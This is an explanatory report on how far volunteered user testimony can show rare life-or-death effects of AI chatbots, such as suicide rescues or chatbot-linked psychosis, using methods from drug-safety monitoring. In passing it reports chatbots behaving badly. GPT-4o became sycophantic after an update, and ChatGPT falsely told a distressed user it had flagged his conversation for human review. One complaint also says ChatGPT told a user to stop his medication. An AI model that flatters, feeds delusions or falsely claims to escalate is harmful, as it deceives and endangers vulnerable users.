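# User testimony as evidence of rare life-or-death effects of AI systems

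## What user testimony is and what it is used to show

User testimony about an AI system is a person's account of what the system did to them or to someone they know. Some accounts concern life and death, with people writing that a chatbot (a program that converses in ordinary language) kept them alive, drove a relative to suicide, or set off a psychosis. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, an AI companion app. Thirty of them volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 accounts that people had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who link a mental health crisis to a chatbot. Clinicians found descriptions of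 delusions in 102 of the accounts, and in four the writer described another person's death by suicide.

Both sets of accounts could be accurate, since a product with hundreds of millions of users may well save some people and harm others. It is harder to determine how much a collection of such accounts can establish about either effect. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale, is the field with the longest experience of this problem. It has worked with volunteered reports for decades, and many of the methods that suit chatbots come from it.

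### Definition and channels

Unsolicited testimony is an account of an AI system's effect that someone gives without being asked. A report is first-hand if it comes from the affected person and second-hand if it comes from a relative, friend or other observer. Writers of rescue reports credit the AI with preventing a grave outcome, while writers of harm reports blame it for causing or worsening one.

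Drug regulators have a near equivalent, the spontaneous report. *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), guidance for drug makers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines it as a direct communication from a health professional or consumer to a company, regulator or other organisation, outside any organised data collection. "Consumer" includes relatives, friends and caregivers, so second-hand reports count. But whether a report is spontaneous depends on how the recipient obtained it. When a drug company systematically monitors social media posts about its product, the FDA treats that as organised data collection and the resulting reports as solicited, even though nobody asked the people who posted for them.

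Whether somebody prompted the writer matters more for weighing testimony, because a prompt affects what people think to mention. The Replika students are a borderline case because they received a $20 gift card for answering a survey about Replika but raised suicide themselves. The Human Line accounts are also borderline, since the group asked no particular person to write but its web form was for reporting harm.

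The FDA guidance also sets a minimum for a reportable case: an event, a suspected product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. Testimony about chatbots often lacks one or more of these, and which are missing depends a good deal on where the person wrote.

| Channel | What it usually records | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| App reviews | A star rating, a date, a few sentences | The writer's identity and earlier health; what happened afterwards |
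| Forum posts | A longer story, a date, other people's replies | Age, country and real name; whether two posts concern the same person |
| Support messages | The user's account with the company, sometimes excerpts of the conversation | Medical history; anything outsiders can inspect |
| Complaints to regulators | A date, a region, an age band, a grievance in free text | Good outcomes; after redaction, any means of tracing the writer |
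| Support groups | Answers to set questions, the kind of harm, the relationship to the affected person | Rescues; users who came to no harm |

Forum posts can be evidence of what people depend on a product for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes an episode from the early 2020s, when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, the company whose language model Replika used, recalled distraught users posting that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Posts like these seldom show whether anyone came to harm when the terms changed.

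A company can check a support message against the conversation log, which nobody else can do without the user's help, but it may never do so. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner who became convinced, over about 300 hours of conversation with OpenAI's ChatGPT, that he had discovered an enormously powerful mathematical formula. Brooks wrote to OpenAI repeatedly, describing his psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. According to Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who studied the whole transcript, the replies were largely generic, and some offered advice on personalisation settings. ChatGPT had also repeatedly generated false assurances that it had flagged the conversation for human review. A complainant in Pennsylvania similarly described waiting hours for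 human help that was promised in ChatGPT's messages but that nobody had arranged. A user who believes such a message has a reason not to write to anyone, and if they don't write, the case goes unreported.

The Pennsylvania complaint appears in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. Gizmodo obtained 93 complaints about ChatGPT through a public records request to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Many had nothing to do with mental health, such as complaints about subscriptions that people could not cancel and washing-machine advice that led to burning skin. Gizmodo could not verify any of the stories because the FTC had removed identifying details. The FTC does not investigate each complaint itself. Its database, Consumer Sentinel, held about 200 complaints about AI companies when FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* was published. A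 spokesperson said the agency uses complaints to direct its investigations and spot trends, but does not respond to each one.

One of the Consumer Sentinel complaints describes both a benefit from an AI model and an alleged harm from its removal. The writer reported that a psychiatrist had seen improvement "with the help of GPT-4o", an OpenAI model, and that the company's abrupt removal of the model brought on shaking and an inability to eat. A form with a single box for "harm caused by AI" would leave out the reported benefit.

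Support groups use forms, which affect what gets recorded. The Human Line Project had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026), some recovering from their own crises and others there as friends or family. Its questionnaire for relatives and friends has thirteen items, including a checklist of harms that ranges from anxiety through loss of child custody to death. It has no item on earlier illness, medication or model version. Morrin and colleagues therefore warn that an outcome missing from an account may still have occurred.

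### Four questions in one report

In March 2025 a woman in Utah complained to the FTC about ChatGPT. She said it was advising her son, who was in what she called a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. A reader might use her complaint as evidence on four different questions: whether this happened, whether the AI made the difference, how common the effect is, and whether it is becoming more common.

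An investigator can answer the first question from records. The conversation log would show what ChatGPT wrote about the medication, and a doctor's notes would show whether the son was ill and when the illness began.

Even if the log and the notes both confirmed her account, they would not show whether ChatGPT made the difference. That depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the AI, or with a different version of it. He might have stopped his medication anyway, and the fact that he already had a prescription suggests that the illness may have come before the chatbot. No document records what would have happened, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as the order of events, the other pressures in his life, and how similar people fare. Comparing him with similar people requires a base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs in such people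 whether or not they use the AI. Every year some people who have never used a chatbot have a first psychotic episode, and when a product has enough users, some of them will have a first episode in a week when they happen to be using it.

Drug safety terminology distinguishes between an event that follows the use of a product and one the product caused. FDA guidance defines an "adverse event" as any unfavourable medical occurrence in a patient exposed to a product, though the product need not have caused it. When someone reports such an event spontaneously, the agency has companies handle it as a suspected reaction even if the reporter expressed no view about the cause. Collecting reports before judging causation is sensible as long as nobody treats the number of reports as a finding that the product caused the events.

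A single case, however solid, cannot show how common the effect is. Estimating a rate requires a count of all cases, including unreported ones, and a measure of exposure, which is the number of people, conversations or person-years (one person using the product for one year) in which the effect could have occurred. Ten reports about an app with 20,000 users suggest a much higher rate than ten about an app with 200 million. The count is also subject to selection bias because people who report differ from people who don't. A support group for people harmed by chatbots will hear few stories of rescue, and a page of glowing app reviews will include few stories of harm. Random samples of users and systematic searches of conversation logs come closer to a rate because the researcher chooses which users or conversations to examine.

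Telling whether an effect is rising requires measuring it the same way at two dates. Raw counts of reports rarely meet this requirement. If a company receives 100 reports one year and 1,000 the next, the product may have ten times as many users. Or a lawsuit or news story may have led people to report experiences they would otherwise have kept to themselves, which drug regulators call stimulated reporting.

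A harm can be real and well documented in one person, but so rare that it hardly affects a decision about the product. An effect can also be fairly common even though no individual case can be proved. If a chatbot slightly raised or lowered the risk of suicide across millions of users, the total number of suicides would change, but no family could know whether the chatbot had made the difference in their case.

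### Why rare effects depend on volunteers

Despite these problems with testimony, a trial of ordinary size cannot replace it for studying rare effects, because of a statistical rule called the rule of three.

Let p be the chance that the effect strikes any one participant. The chance that it strikes none of n participants is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the trial ends with no cases, the highest p still compatible with that result, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

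(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If no events occur in a trial of 1,000 people, the true rate could therefore still be about 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%, the example Aronson gives in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula for samples of more than 30 people. They had in mind surgeons who reported a series of operations without a death and concluded that the risk was zero.

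A study of about 1,000 people can miss a rare effect that would still reach millions of users. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. If a study of that size had recorded no psychosis, a rate of 0.3% would still have been possible. A year later, 800 million people were using ChatGPT weekly, and 0.3% of them is 2.4 million.

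*Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (Onakpoya, 2017) uses the same equation to show that researchers must study 3,000 people for a 95% chance of observing at least one case of a reaction that affects 1 person in 1,000. This calculation assumes the reaction never occurs without the drug. Suicide attempts and psychoses do occur without chatbots, so one case in a trial would be little evidence that a chatbot caused it, and the trial would have to be much larger to show a difference between users and non-users.

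Volunteers, by contrast, come from the entire population of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received a burst of odd emails from people who described extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar". At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The emails were a signal, meaning a pattern in reports that justifies investigation but does not establish cause. Because they were full of praise for ChatGPT, anyone sorting the inbox into praise and complaints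 would have classed them as praise and could have missed the warning.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that some incidents may be invisible to the companies that build and run AI systems, and that finding them depends entirely on the people affected. It cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were incidents in running services, so the percentage does not carry over to suicide or psychosis. The human share there is probably higher, because software can detect a failing server far more easily than what a user does after closing the app. Yet the paper found little work on how to help members of the public report what they see.

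### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users. In one year, its maker receives 400 rescue reports from people who credit the chatbot with stopping a suicide attempt, and 60 harm reports from people who blame it for one. What do those numbers show?

The 400 rescue reports and 60 harm reports would show that 340 attempts were prevented on balance only if all 460 reports were true and people in the two situations were equally likely to write in. The 400 people would also have to have been certain to attempt suicide without the chatbot, and the 60 certain not to. Even then, 340 would be a number of attempts rather than lives, since most people who attempt suicide survive. Dividing by exposure gives 4 rescue reports and 0.6 harm reports per million users, but treating these as rates of actual rescues and harms requires the same assumptions.

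The maker of the invented chatbot also couldn't set the reports aside and wait for a trial. If the 60 harm reports covered every case, a trial would need 5 million participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by the rule of three. The same calculation for the 400 rescues gives 750,000. The 460 reports may therefore be the earliest evidence anyone gets of either effect. To use them, the maker would need to find out how many of the 400 people would have survived that night without a suicide attempt even without the chatbot, and how many people had experiences similar to the 60 but never reported them.

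## Who reports and who stays silent

The number of reports that reach a company depends on how many people could have experienced the effect, how often it occurs, and how many of those affected ever tell anyone who keeps count:

expected reports = exposure × rate of the effect × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of affected people whose cases someone reports. A company knows fairly well how many people use its system, and it can count the reports it receives. From these it can estimate only the product of the effect's rate and the reporting rate, not either one separately. A rare effect that is nearly always reported can produce as many reports as a common effect that hardly anyone reports.

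The maker of the invented chatbot received 400 rescue reports and 60 harm reports. Dividing each count by an assumed reporting rate gives the number of events behind it:

| Assumed reporting rates (invented example) | Rescues implied | Harms implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of both groups | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| 10% of the rescued, 1.5% of the harmed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 10% of the rescued, 1% of the harmed | 4,000 | 6,000 |

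The same 460 reports fit a chatbot that prevents 17,000 more suicide attempts than it causes and one that causes 2,000 more than it prevents. The sign changes when rescued people are 400/60, or about 6.7, times as likely to report as harmed people. Nothing in the reports reveals that ratio. (The calculation still assumes that every report is true, and also that nobody reports twice.)

Vaccine researchers have measured a sixfold difference in reporting. Miller and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, compared volunteered reports in the United States with rates from a separate set of vaccine safety studies. VAERS captured 13% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after influenza vaccine, and 76% after the 2009 pandemic influenza vaccine. Doctors and the public were watching the pandemic vaccine closely, which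 probably explains much of the gap.

Unequal reporting can also distort a comparison between two products. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (Correcher-Martínez, Viciedo-Mata and colleagues, 2026) used health records from Spain's Valencia region to study a rare nerve disorder. It found 69 cases within 42 days of a COVID-19 vaccination, but the regional drug safety centre had received reports of only 19. The centre had reports of 61% of the cases after adenovirus vaccines, such as AstraZeneca's, but only 16% of those after mRNA vaccines, such as Pfizer's. According to the health records, the risk per dose was 2.8 times as high after the adenovirus vaccines. Based on the reports alone, it would have appeared about eleven times as high. The researchers suggest that an earlier alarm about blood clots had drawn more attention to the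 adenovirus vaccines. They also caution that nobody checked the 69 diagnoses by hand, so some of the unreported cases may have been misdiagnosed.

### Why the drug figure does not transfer

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies compared the reactions researchers found through intensive monitoring with those that had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

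Applying this figure to chatbots can't show whether rescues outnumber harms, which is the question that matters most. If only 6% of cases are reported, multiplying the reports by about 17 should give the true number, which for the invented chatbot would be about 6,700 rescues and 1,000 harms. But multiplying both counts by the same factor never changes which is larger, so the calculation assumes that the larger count of reports reflects the larger number of cases. The size of the factor is also doubtful. In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of cases went unreported, so the factor could be anything from about 6 to 50.

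Later work makes a single figure look even less useful. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (Alatawi and Hansen, 2017) compared reports to the FDA with the number of events expected from each drug's use. For statins, the share reported ranged from roughly 0.01% to 44%, depending on the event. For some events linked to biological drugs, there were more reports than expected events. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had filed reports for 72% of patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* estimates that 6.1% of drug-induced kidney injuries in France were recorded in the national reporting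 database.

Drugs and chatbots also differ in ways that a better average would not remove. Health professionals file many drug reports, and *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a review that had tied under-reporting strongly to those professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Most chatbot users have no professional watching for side effects. Drugs also have an official reporting channel. A patient can write to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must pass the report on. Researchers can estimate how many drug reactions go unreported because hospital records give them a second count, but hospitals don't routinely record whether a patient was talking to a chatbot. Most importantly for the invented example, the drug figures concern harms and include no estimate of how often people report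 that a product saved their life.

Without a measured reporting rate, an analyst can at least ask who is missing from the reports and whether their absence makes the product look better or worse.

### The dead, the departed and the deluded

People whom a chatbot rescued from suicide can write about it afterwards, but people who died cannot. Relatives can report a chatbot's possible role in a death only if they know about the chatbot, and they may never see the conversation. If the person lived alone and deleted the log, there may be no one to connect the death to the chatbot.

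Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British hospital records with volunteered reports and found that fatal reactions appeared to be less under-reported than others. With drugs, though, a doctor usually knows what the patient took.

Death also prevents reports from people whom the chatbot neither helped nor harmed. Suppose that 10,000 users of the invented chatbot told it they planned to kill themselves, and that the conversation made no difference to any of them. Only those who survived, for whatever reason, could write about having talked to the chatbot that night. The company would receive moving and sincere rescue reports about a product with no effect. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by those who came through it.

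User feedback can also miss people who have quit the product. A company that asks for feedback inside its app reaches only those who still open it. Maples and colleagues surveyed students who used Replika, so they were less likely to reach a student who had deleted it after it made them worse. Quitting may hide rescues too, since someone who used a chatbot through one terrible month may not need it afterwards. But people who feel harmed have more reason to quit, so samples of current users probably overrepresent those who benefited.

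Delusions are harder still to report because the person who has one believes it. Psychosis often impairs insight, the psychiatric term for awareness of one's own illness. The people who wrote to Sam Altman in March 2025 about their extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT were full of praise. Allan Brooks could complain of psychological harm only once he had stopped believing in his formula. The same episode can therefore produce praise at first and a complaint later, or only praise if the person never recovers. A company counting one year's reports would include the praise and miss harms that people had yet to recognise.

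Relatives may notice the delusion before the user does, so second-hand reports are especially valuable here. Drug safety has a milder version of this problem. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* points out that even reactions with severe symptoms can go unreported because nobody recognises that the drug might be responsible.

### Shame, language and nowhere to write

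Someone who knows what happened may still keep quiet out of shame. People who report a rescue have to admit that they were suicidal. People who report a chatbot-related psychosis have to admit that they were psychotic and, as some readers will see it, that a computer program fooled them. Shame probably suppresses more harm reports than rescue reports, but nobody has measured the difference.

Many patients don't know that they can report a drug reaction. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions* describes a review of 21 studies in which people failed to report because they were unaware of the reporting systems or confused by them. Those who did report often wanted to spare other patients the same experience. That motive favours reports of harm, since people who were rescued have no harm to warn others about. Chatbot users have even less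 guidance on reporting, because most countries have no equivalent of drug regulators' reporting forms for them.

Language also limits which reports researchers see. A search restricted to English will miss posts by a user who writes only in Japanese, even if they are public. Even for drugs, despite decades of data, the FDA says there is little information on how sex, age, income, race and ethnicity may influence who reports.

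### Extreme experiences

Among people who are able and willing to write, those with something dramatic to tell are the most likely to do so. Online product ratings commonly form a J-shaped distribution, with many five-star reviews, fewer one-star reviews and even fewer in between. This is partly because people choose products they expect to like, and partly because those who find a product adequate seldom review it.

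Reports of life-or-death effects come disproportionately from people who believe that a chatbot changed their lives. A slight change in mood across a million users would give few of them anything to report. Rescues and psychoses are both extreme, so selection for extreme experiences doesn't by itself show which way the reports lean. Public reviews tend to follow a J-shaped distribution, with more very positive ratings than very negative ones, which gives some reason to expect that they will overrepresent rescues. The departure of unhappy users would strengthen that tendency.

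Extreme experiences also lead some people to write about them repeatedly, so counting posts can overstate the number of cases. For example, one person might post fifty times about a single night.

### Lawsuits, payment and the news

The reporting rate is unknown, and even if it has been steady, publicity can change it within days. *Post-marketing safety profile of meningococcal group B vaccines*, an analysis of American vaccine reports, lists media attention and litigation among the influences that can stimulate reporting in biased ways. People learn from a lawsuit that their experience has a name, that others share it and that somebody may be liable. Some of the resulting reports will describe true cases that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so a rise in reports after publicity is not evidence of dishonesty.

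Families have a financial reason to report a death because they can sue over it, while nobody can claim damages for having been rescued. A company that paid for testimonials would encourage reports of rescues instead. The $20 gift cards for the Replika students were less of a problem in this respect, since students received the same card whatever they said about suicide.

News coverage shows how strong the combined selection can be. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News for reports of psychiatric crises linked to chatbots. They screened 214 articles and kept 71, which described 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles whose outcome they could code, 35 concerned a suicide, but only four of the 185 Human Line accounts described another person's suicide. The comparison is between articles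 and accounts, and one death can generate many articles. That repetition is part of how news selects, because editors return to a death and its court case but may never cover a man who spent three weeks convinced that he had made a great discovery.

Lawsuits did much to make these cases visible. Chung and colleagues recorded whether a lawsuit was mentioned for 45 of 71 articles, and 42 of those mentioned one. The other 26 had no entry, so at least 59% of the 71 mentioned a lawsuit. The researchers point out that litigation gives journalists a structured story, identifiable people and documents such as chat transcripts. It rarely gave them independent medical evidence. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, and police or medical documents in one. Only four of the 71 explicitly acknowledged another possible explanation.

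The researchers searched for words such as "suicide", "psychosis" and "crisis" and kept only articles about a deterioration, so rescues could not appear in this collection. That was a reasonable way to study reported harms, but comparing the 36 cases with grateful app reviews would mostly show differences in how the two sets were collected.

### The #Keep4o campaign

The largest body of public testimony in favour of one AI model came from people trying to stop its removal. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests spread on the social network X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever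 model the user had chosen. Many users thought the company was covertly removing GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The #keep4o Community (2026) rejected the figure in a press release because the denominator included about 800 million people, most of them on free accounts without access to GPT-4o. The objection is fair if the figure is meant to show how popular the model was among people who could select it. But the absolute number matters more for estimating how many people the removal might affect, and 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000.

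In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the first protest. She collected 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers read and coded them all. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users called GPT-4o a lifeline, and one wrote that it "saved me from anxiety and depression". But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people writing for a public audience may amplify their grief or outrage.

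*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) presents a much larger collection, covering the whole campaign up to the end of March 2026. It contains 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten posts each. Even if every account belonged to a different daily user of GPT-4o, the accounts would represent less than 1% of the model's 800,000 daily users. The collection also lacks posts that users had deleted or that X's search no longer returned.

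The timing of the posts shows stimulated reporting. Posting spiked when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, rose again after the announcement on 29 January, and was highest around the retirement in February. Users posted more after the announcement because they had a deadline and, since the August protest had succeeded, good reason to think that writing might work, not because GPT-4o had suddenly started helping more people. Posts about the distress of losing the model are different because the announcement could have caused that distress, so a surge in them may partly reflect a real surge in harm.

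Much of what people posted was not testimony about an effect. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to sort the posts. About 15% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about experience with GPT-4o, and that category included creative work and practical help as well as companionship and loss. Among posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, and 42% wanted access restored. Another 13% objected to portrayals of users as addicted, delusional or fake, which suggests that many knew that admitting dependence could be held against them.

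The exact numbers are provisional. Wu has so far tested only the coding of users' reasons, on 200 posts, and agreement on single categories was moderate to good. A case file that the #Keep4o Community (2026) published in May cites an analysis of a collection of the same size and period. The leading reason in that analysis, "Trusted Relationship", has 4,951 posts, while Wu counts 8,403 under "Trust and Relational Continuity". The definitions may have changed along with the names, but such a large difference shows how much a count of posts can depend on the coding rules.

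The campaign also ran its own survey, which had 604 respondents by the February press release and 645 by the May case file. Three quarters said their human relationships improved while they had stable access to GPT-4o, and 1% reported worse social outcomes. The campaign compared the improvement in respondents' "life state" to the effect of antidepressants, but the two aren't comparable. Antidepressant trials measure the difference between patients who took the drug and similar patients who took a placebo, while this survey asked people to rate their own lives before, during and after access to a model they were campaigning to keep. The survey did include former users, but 97% of them gave the automatic switching of models as a reason for leaving. They were mostly people who had wanted more of GPT-4o, and someone whom the model had drawn into a delusion had little reason to answer.

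Alongside the survey, one supporter built an archive called the 4o Resonance Library, which grew from over 1,070 testimonies in February to over 1,300 in May. Contributors credit GPT-4o with helping them manage trauma, finish doctorates and overcome insomnia. One caregiver wrote that five years of irritable bowel syndrome ended after two weeks with the model. The case file also lists "medication reduced or eliminated" among the benefits. The mother in Utah who complained to the FTC considered advice against medication a harm. Whether stopping a medicine counts as a rescue or a harm depends on the patient, the medicine and what happened next, and a one-paragraph testimony may include none of this information.

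Research findings also changed when the campaign reported them. Lai found that rights-based protest appeared in 52% of posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. The 52% figure was based on 31 posts, and she called the pattern suggestive. The press release said her analysis "proves" that the uprising was mathematically predictable. It also said her study had established a neurological form of bereavement, although she had studied the wording of posts and had not examined anyone's brain.

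### What campaign testimony is still good for

A campaign changes who writes, when and how forcefully, but this doesn't make the testimonies false. If investigators confirmed five rescues from conversation logs and medical records, at least five people would have been rescued, whatever prompted them to write. Confirmed cases therefore establish a minimum number of rescues, but not the total or how rescues compare with harms.

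The posts can also suggest questions that researchers might not have thought to ask. Of the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% cited the lack of an equivalent among newer models. Researchers can test that claim in a laboratory by comparing the models. In other posts, users describe being switched to a different model while they were in distress. OpenAI could look for such switches in its logs and see what users did next.

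A post from early 2025 that mentions in passing that GPT-4o talked the writer out of a suicide attempt deserves more weight than a similar post from February 2026, because the earlier writer was not trying to prevent the model's removal. An investigator could search the later writers' histories for earlier mentions of the same event. An earlier mention would show that the story predates the campaign against the removal, though it would not prove that the chatbot prevented the suicide.

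The pressure to testify has continued since OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In October 2026, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, described supporters asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so others could run it. OpenAI now plans to retire two older ChatGPT voice modes on 11 December. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a Change.org petition, says that customers depend on one of them for accessibility and other purposes. A company could better find out what people rely on a product for by asking a random sample of users before it announces a retirement date.

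## Turning reviews, posts and complaints into countable cases

A user who writes "ChatGPT saved my life" may have put away a bottle of pills during the conversation, or may have finished an essay on time. Reviewers who decide while reading which reports to count can easily include the stories they expected to find. They can guard against this by writing a case definition, a set of criteria for which reports count as cases, before they start reading.

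Drug safety has a usable rule for how serious an event must be to count as life-threatening. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), the European edition of the international text behind the FDA's guidance, applies the term only if the patient was at risk of death at the time of the event. The definition excludes events that might have killed the patient had they been more severe.

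The maker of the invented chatbot could define a rescue case as a person who intended to kill themselves on the day of the conversation, had a method in mind, made no attempt in the next 24 hours and credits the chatbot. A harm case would be a person who attempted suicide within 24 hours of a conversation and blames the chatbot. The 24-hour window is arbitrary but should be the same for both. If the maker accepted any grateful message as a rescue but required hospital records for a harm, the ratio of 400 to 60 would partly reflect that difference in standards. Neither definition requires that the chatbot caused the outcome. Investigators judge that separately, using scales designed for the purpose.

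Psychosis is harder to define. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes AI-associated psychosis, which is not a recognised diagnosis, as the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms in association with intensive or prolonged use of generative AI. The number of cases depends heavily on what "intensive" means. Morrin and colleagues defined it as use during most waking hours, or repeated sessions lasting at least eight hours or overnight. They found such use in 42 of the 185 accounts from the Human Line Project, so a definition that required it would exclude more than three quarters of them. Clinicians found delusions in 102 of the accounts but hallucinations in only six, and some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions" for this reason.

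### What to record

A drug report that lacks any of the four minimum elements (reporter, patient, product and event) does not qualify for submission to a regulator, but the European Medicines Agency expects the company to try to obtain the missing information. App reviews often lack even a clear description of the event. In *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika reviews, 317 of the relevant reviews (39.6%) gave too little detail for the researchers to classify what the chatbot had done. Such reports are worth keeping in a separate file, because many vague complaints about the same thing can still be a signal.

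Chatbots need some further fields:

| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Product and model version | Companies replace the model while the product keeps its name |
| Dates of first use, of the event and of the report | To establish the order of events and to spot reports that followed publicity |
| Length and intensity of use | To compare the person with other users |
| Memory, custom instructions and persona | The same model can respond differently under different settings |
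| Earlier illness, medication and other help at the time | To find the right base rate and other possible causes |
| Consent to inspect the chat, and a way to make contact | To check what the chatbot wrote and what happened afterwards |

People seldom supply these details unless someone asks. In the Human Line accounts, Morrin and colleagues could establish the length of chatbot use in 64 of 185 cases, and in only five of the 90 that came from relatives and other observers. They had onset dates for 86 cases, which cluster between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree, and in the same month it let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Either change, or growth in the number of users, might have contributed to the cluster. An investigator who knew each person's model version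 and memory setting could begin to separate these explanations.

### Removing duplicates

The Human Line Project received 137 first-hand and 100 second-hand responses. Screening for duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand responses. This removed 31% of the first-hand responses and 10% of the second-hand ones, a difference that matters when comparing the two groups.

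Several people may report the same case, as drug regulators expect. A mother and her son might both fill in a form about his breakdown, and once the group has removed the names, researchers would struggle to spot the duplicate. Duplicates also occur between collections. The largest published study of chat logs from people with chatbot-related delusions recruited partly through the Human Line Project and partly through journalists. Adding its 19 participants to the 185 accounts and the 36 cases that Chung and colleagues found in the news could therefore count one person three times. An organisation that holds the names could prevent this by giving each affected person a code before it passes the reports on.

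### How well two readers agree

Two people should code each report without seeing each other's answers, because a single reader's mistakes would go unnoticed. But the percentage of reports on which they agree can be misleading. If two readers, without reading the reports, each independently marked a random 5% as involving violence, they would still agree on about 90% of them (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905).

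Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each reader uses each category. Kappa is 1 if the readers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Pairs of clinicians coded the Human Line accounts, and a third clinician settled disagreements. The table gives agreement before that step. The chance agreement and the number of disagreements are calculated from the published percentages and kappas.

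| Feature | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Disagreements | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary admission to hospital | 93.5% | about 70% | 0.78 | 12 | 16 |
| Harm to others | 93.5% | about 91% | 0.27 | 12 | 5 |
| Delusions | 70.8% | about 39% | 0.52 | 54 | 102 |
| Recovery | 77.8% | about 66% | 0.35 | 41 | 8 |

The readers agreed equally often about involuntary admission and harm to others, but the kappas differ widely. Hardly any account mentioned harm to others, so two readers who marked nearly everything "not mentioned" would have agreed on 91% of accounts by chance. The readers disagreed on more than twice as many accounts as the five in the final count.

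Four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide, and the readers agreed every time. A death is easier to recognise in a short account than a delusion, which depends on how firmly the person held a belief and whether they ever tested it. The count of 102 for delusions is therefore less reliable than the count of four for deaths.

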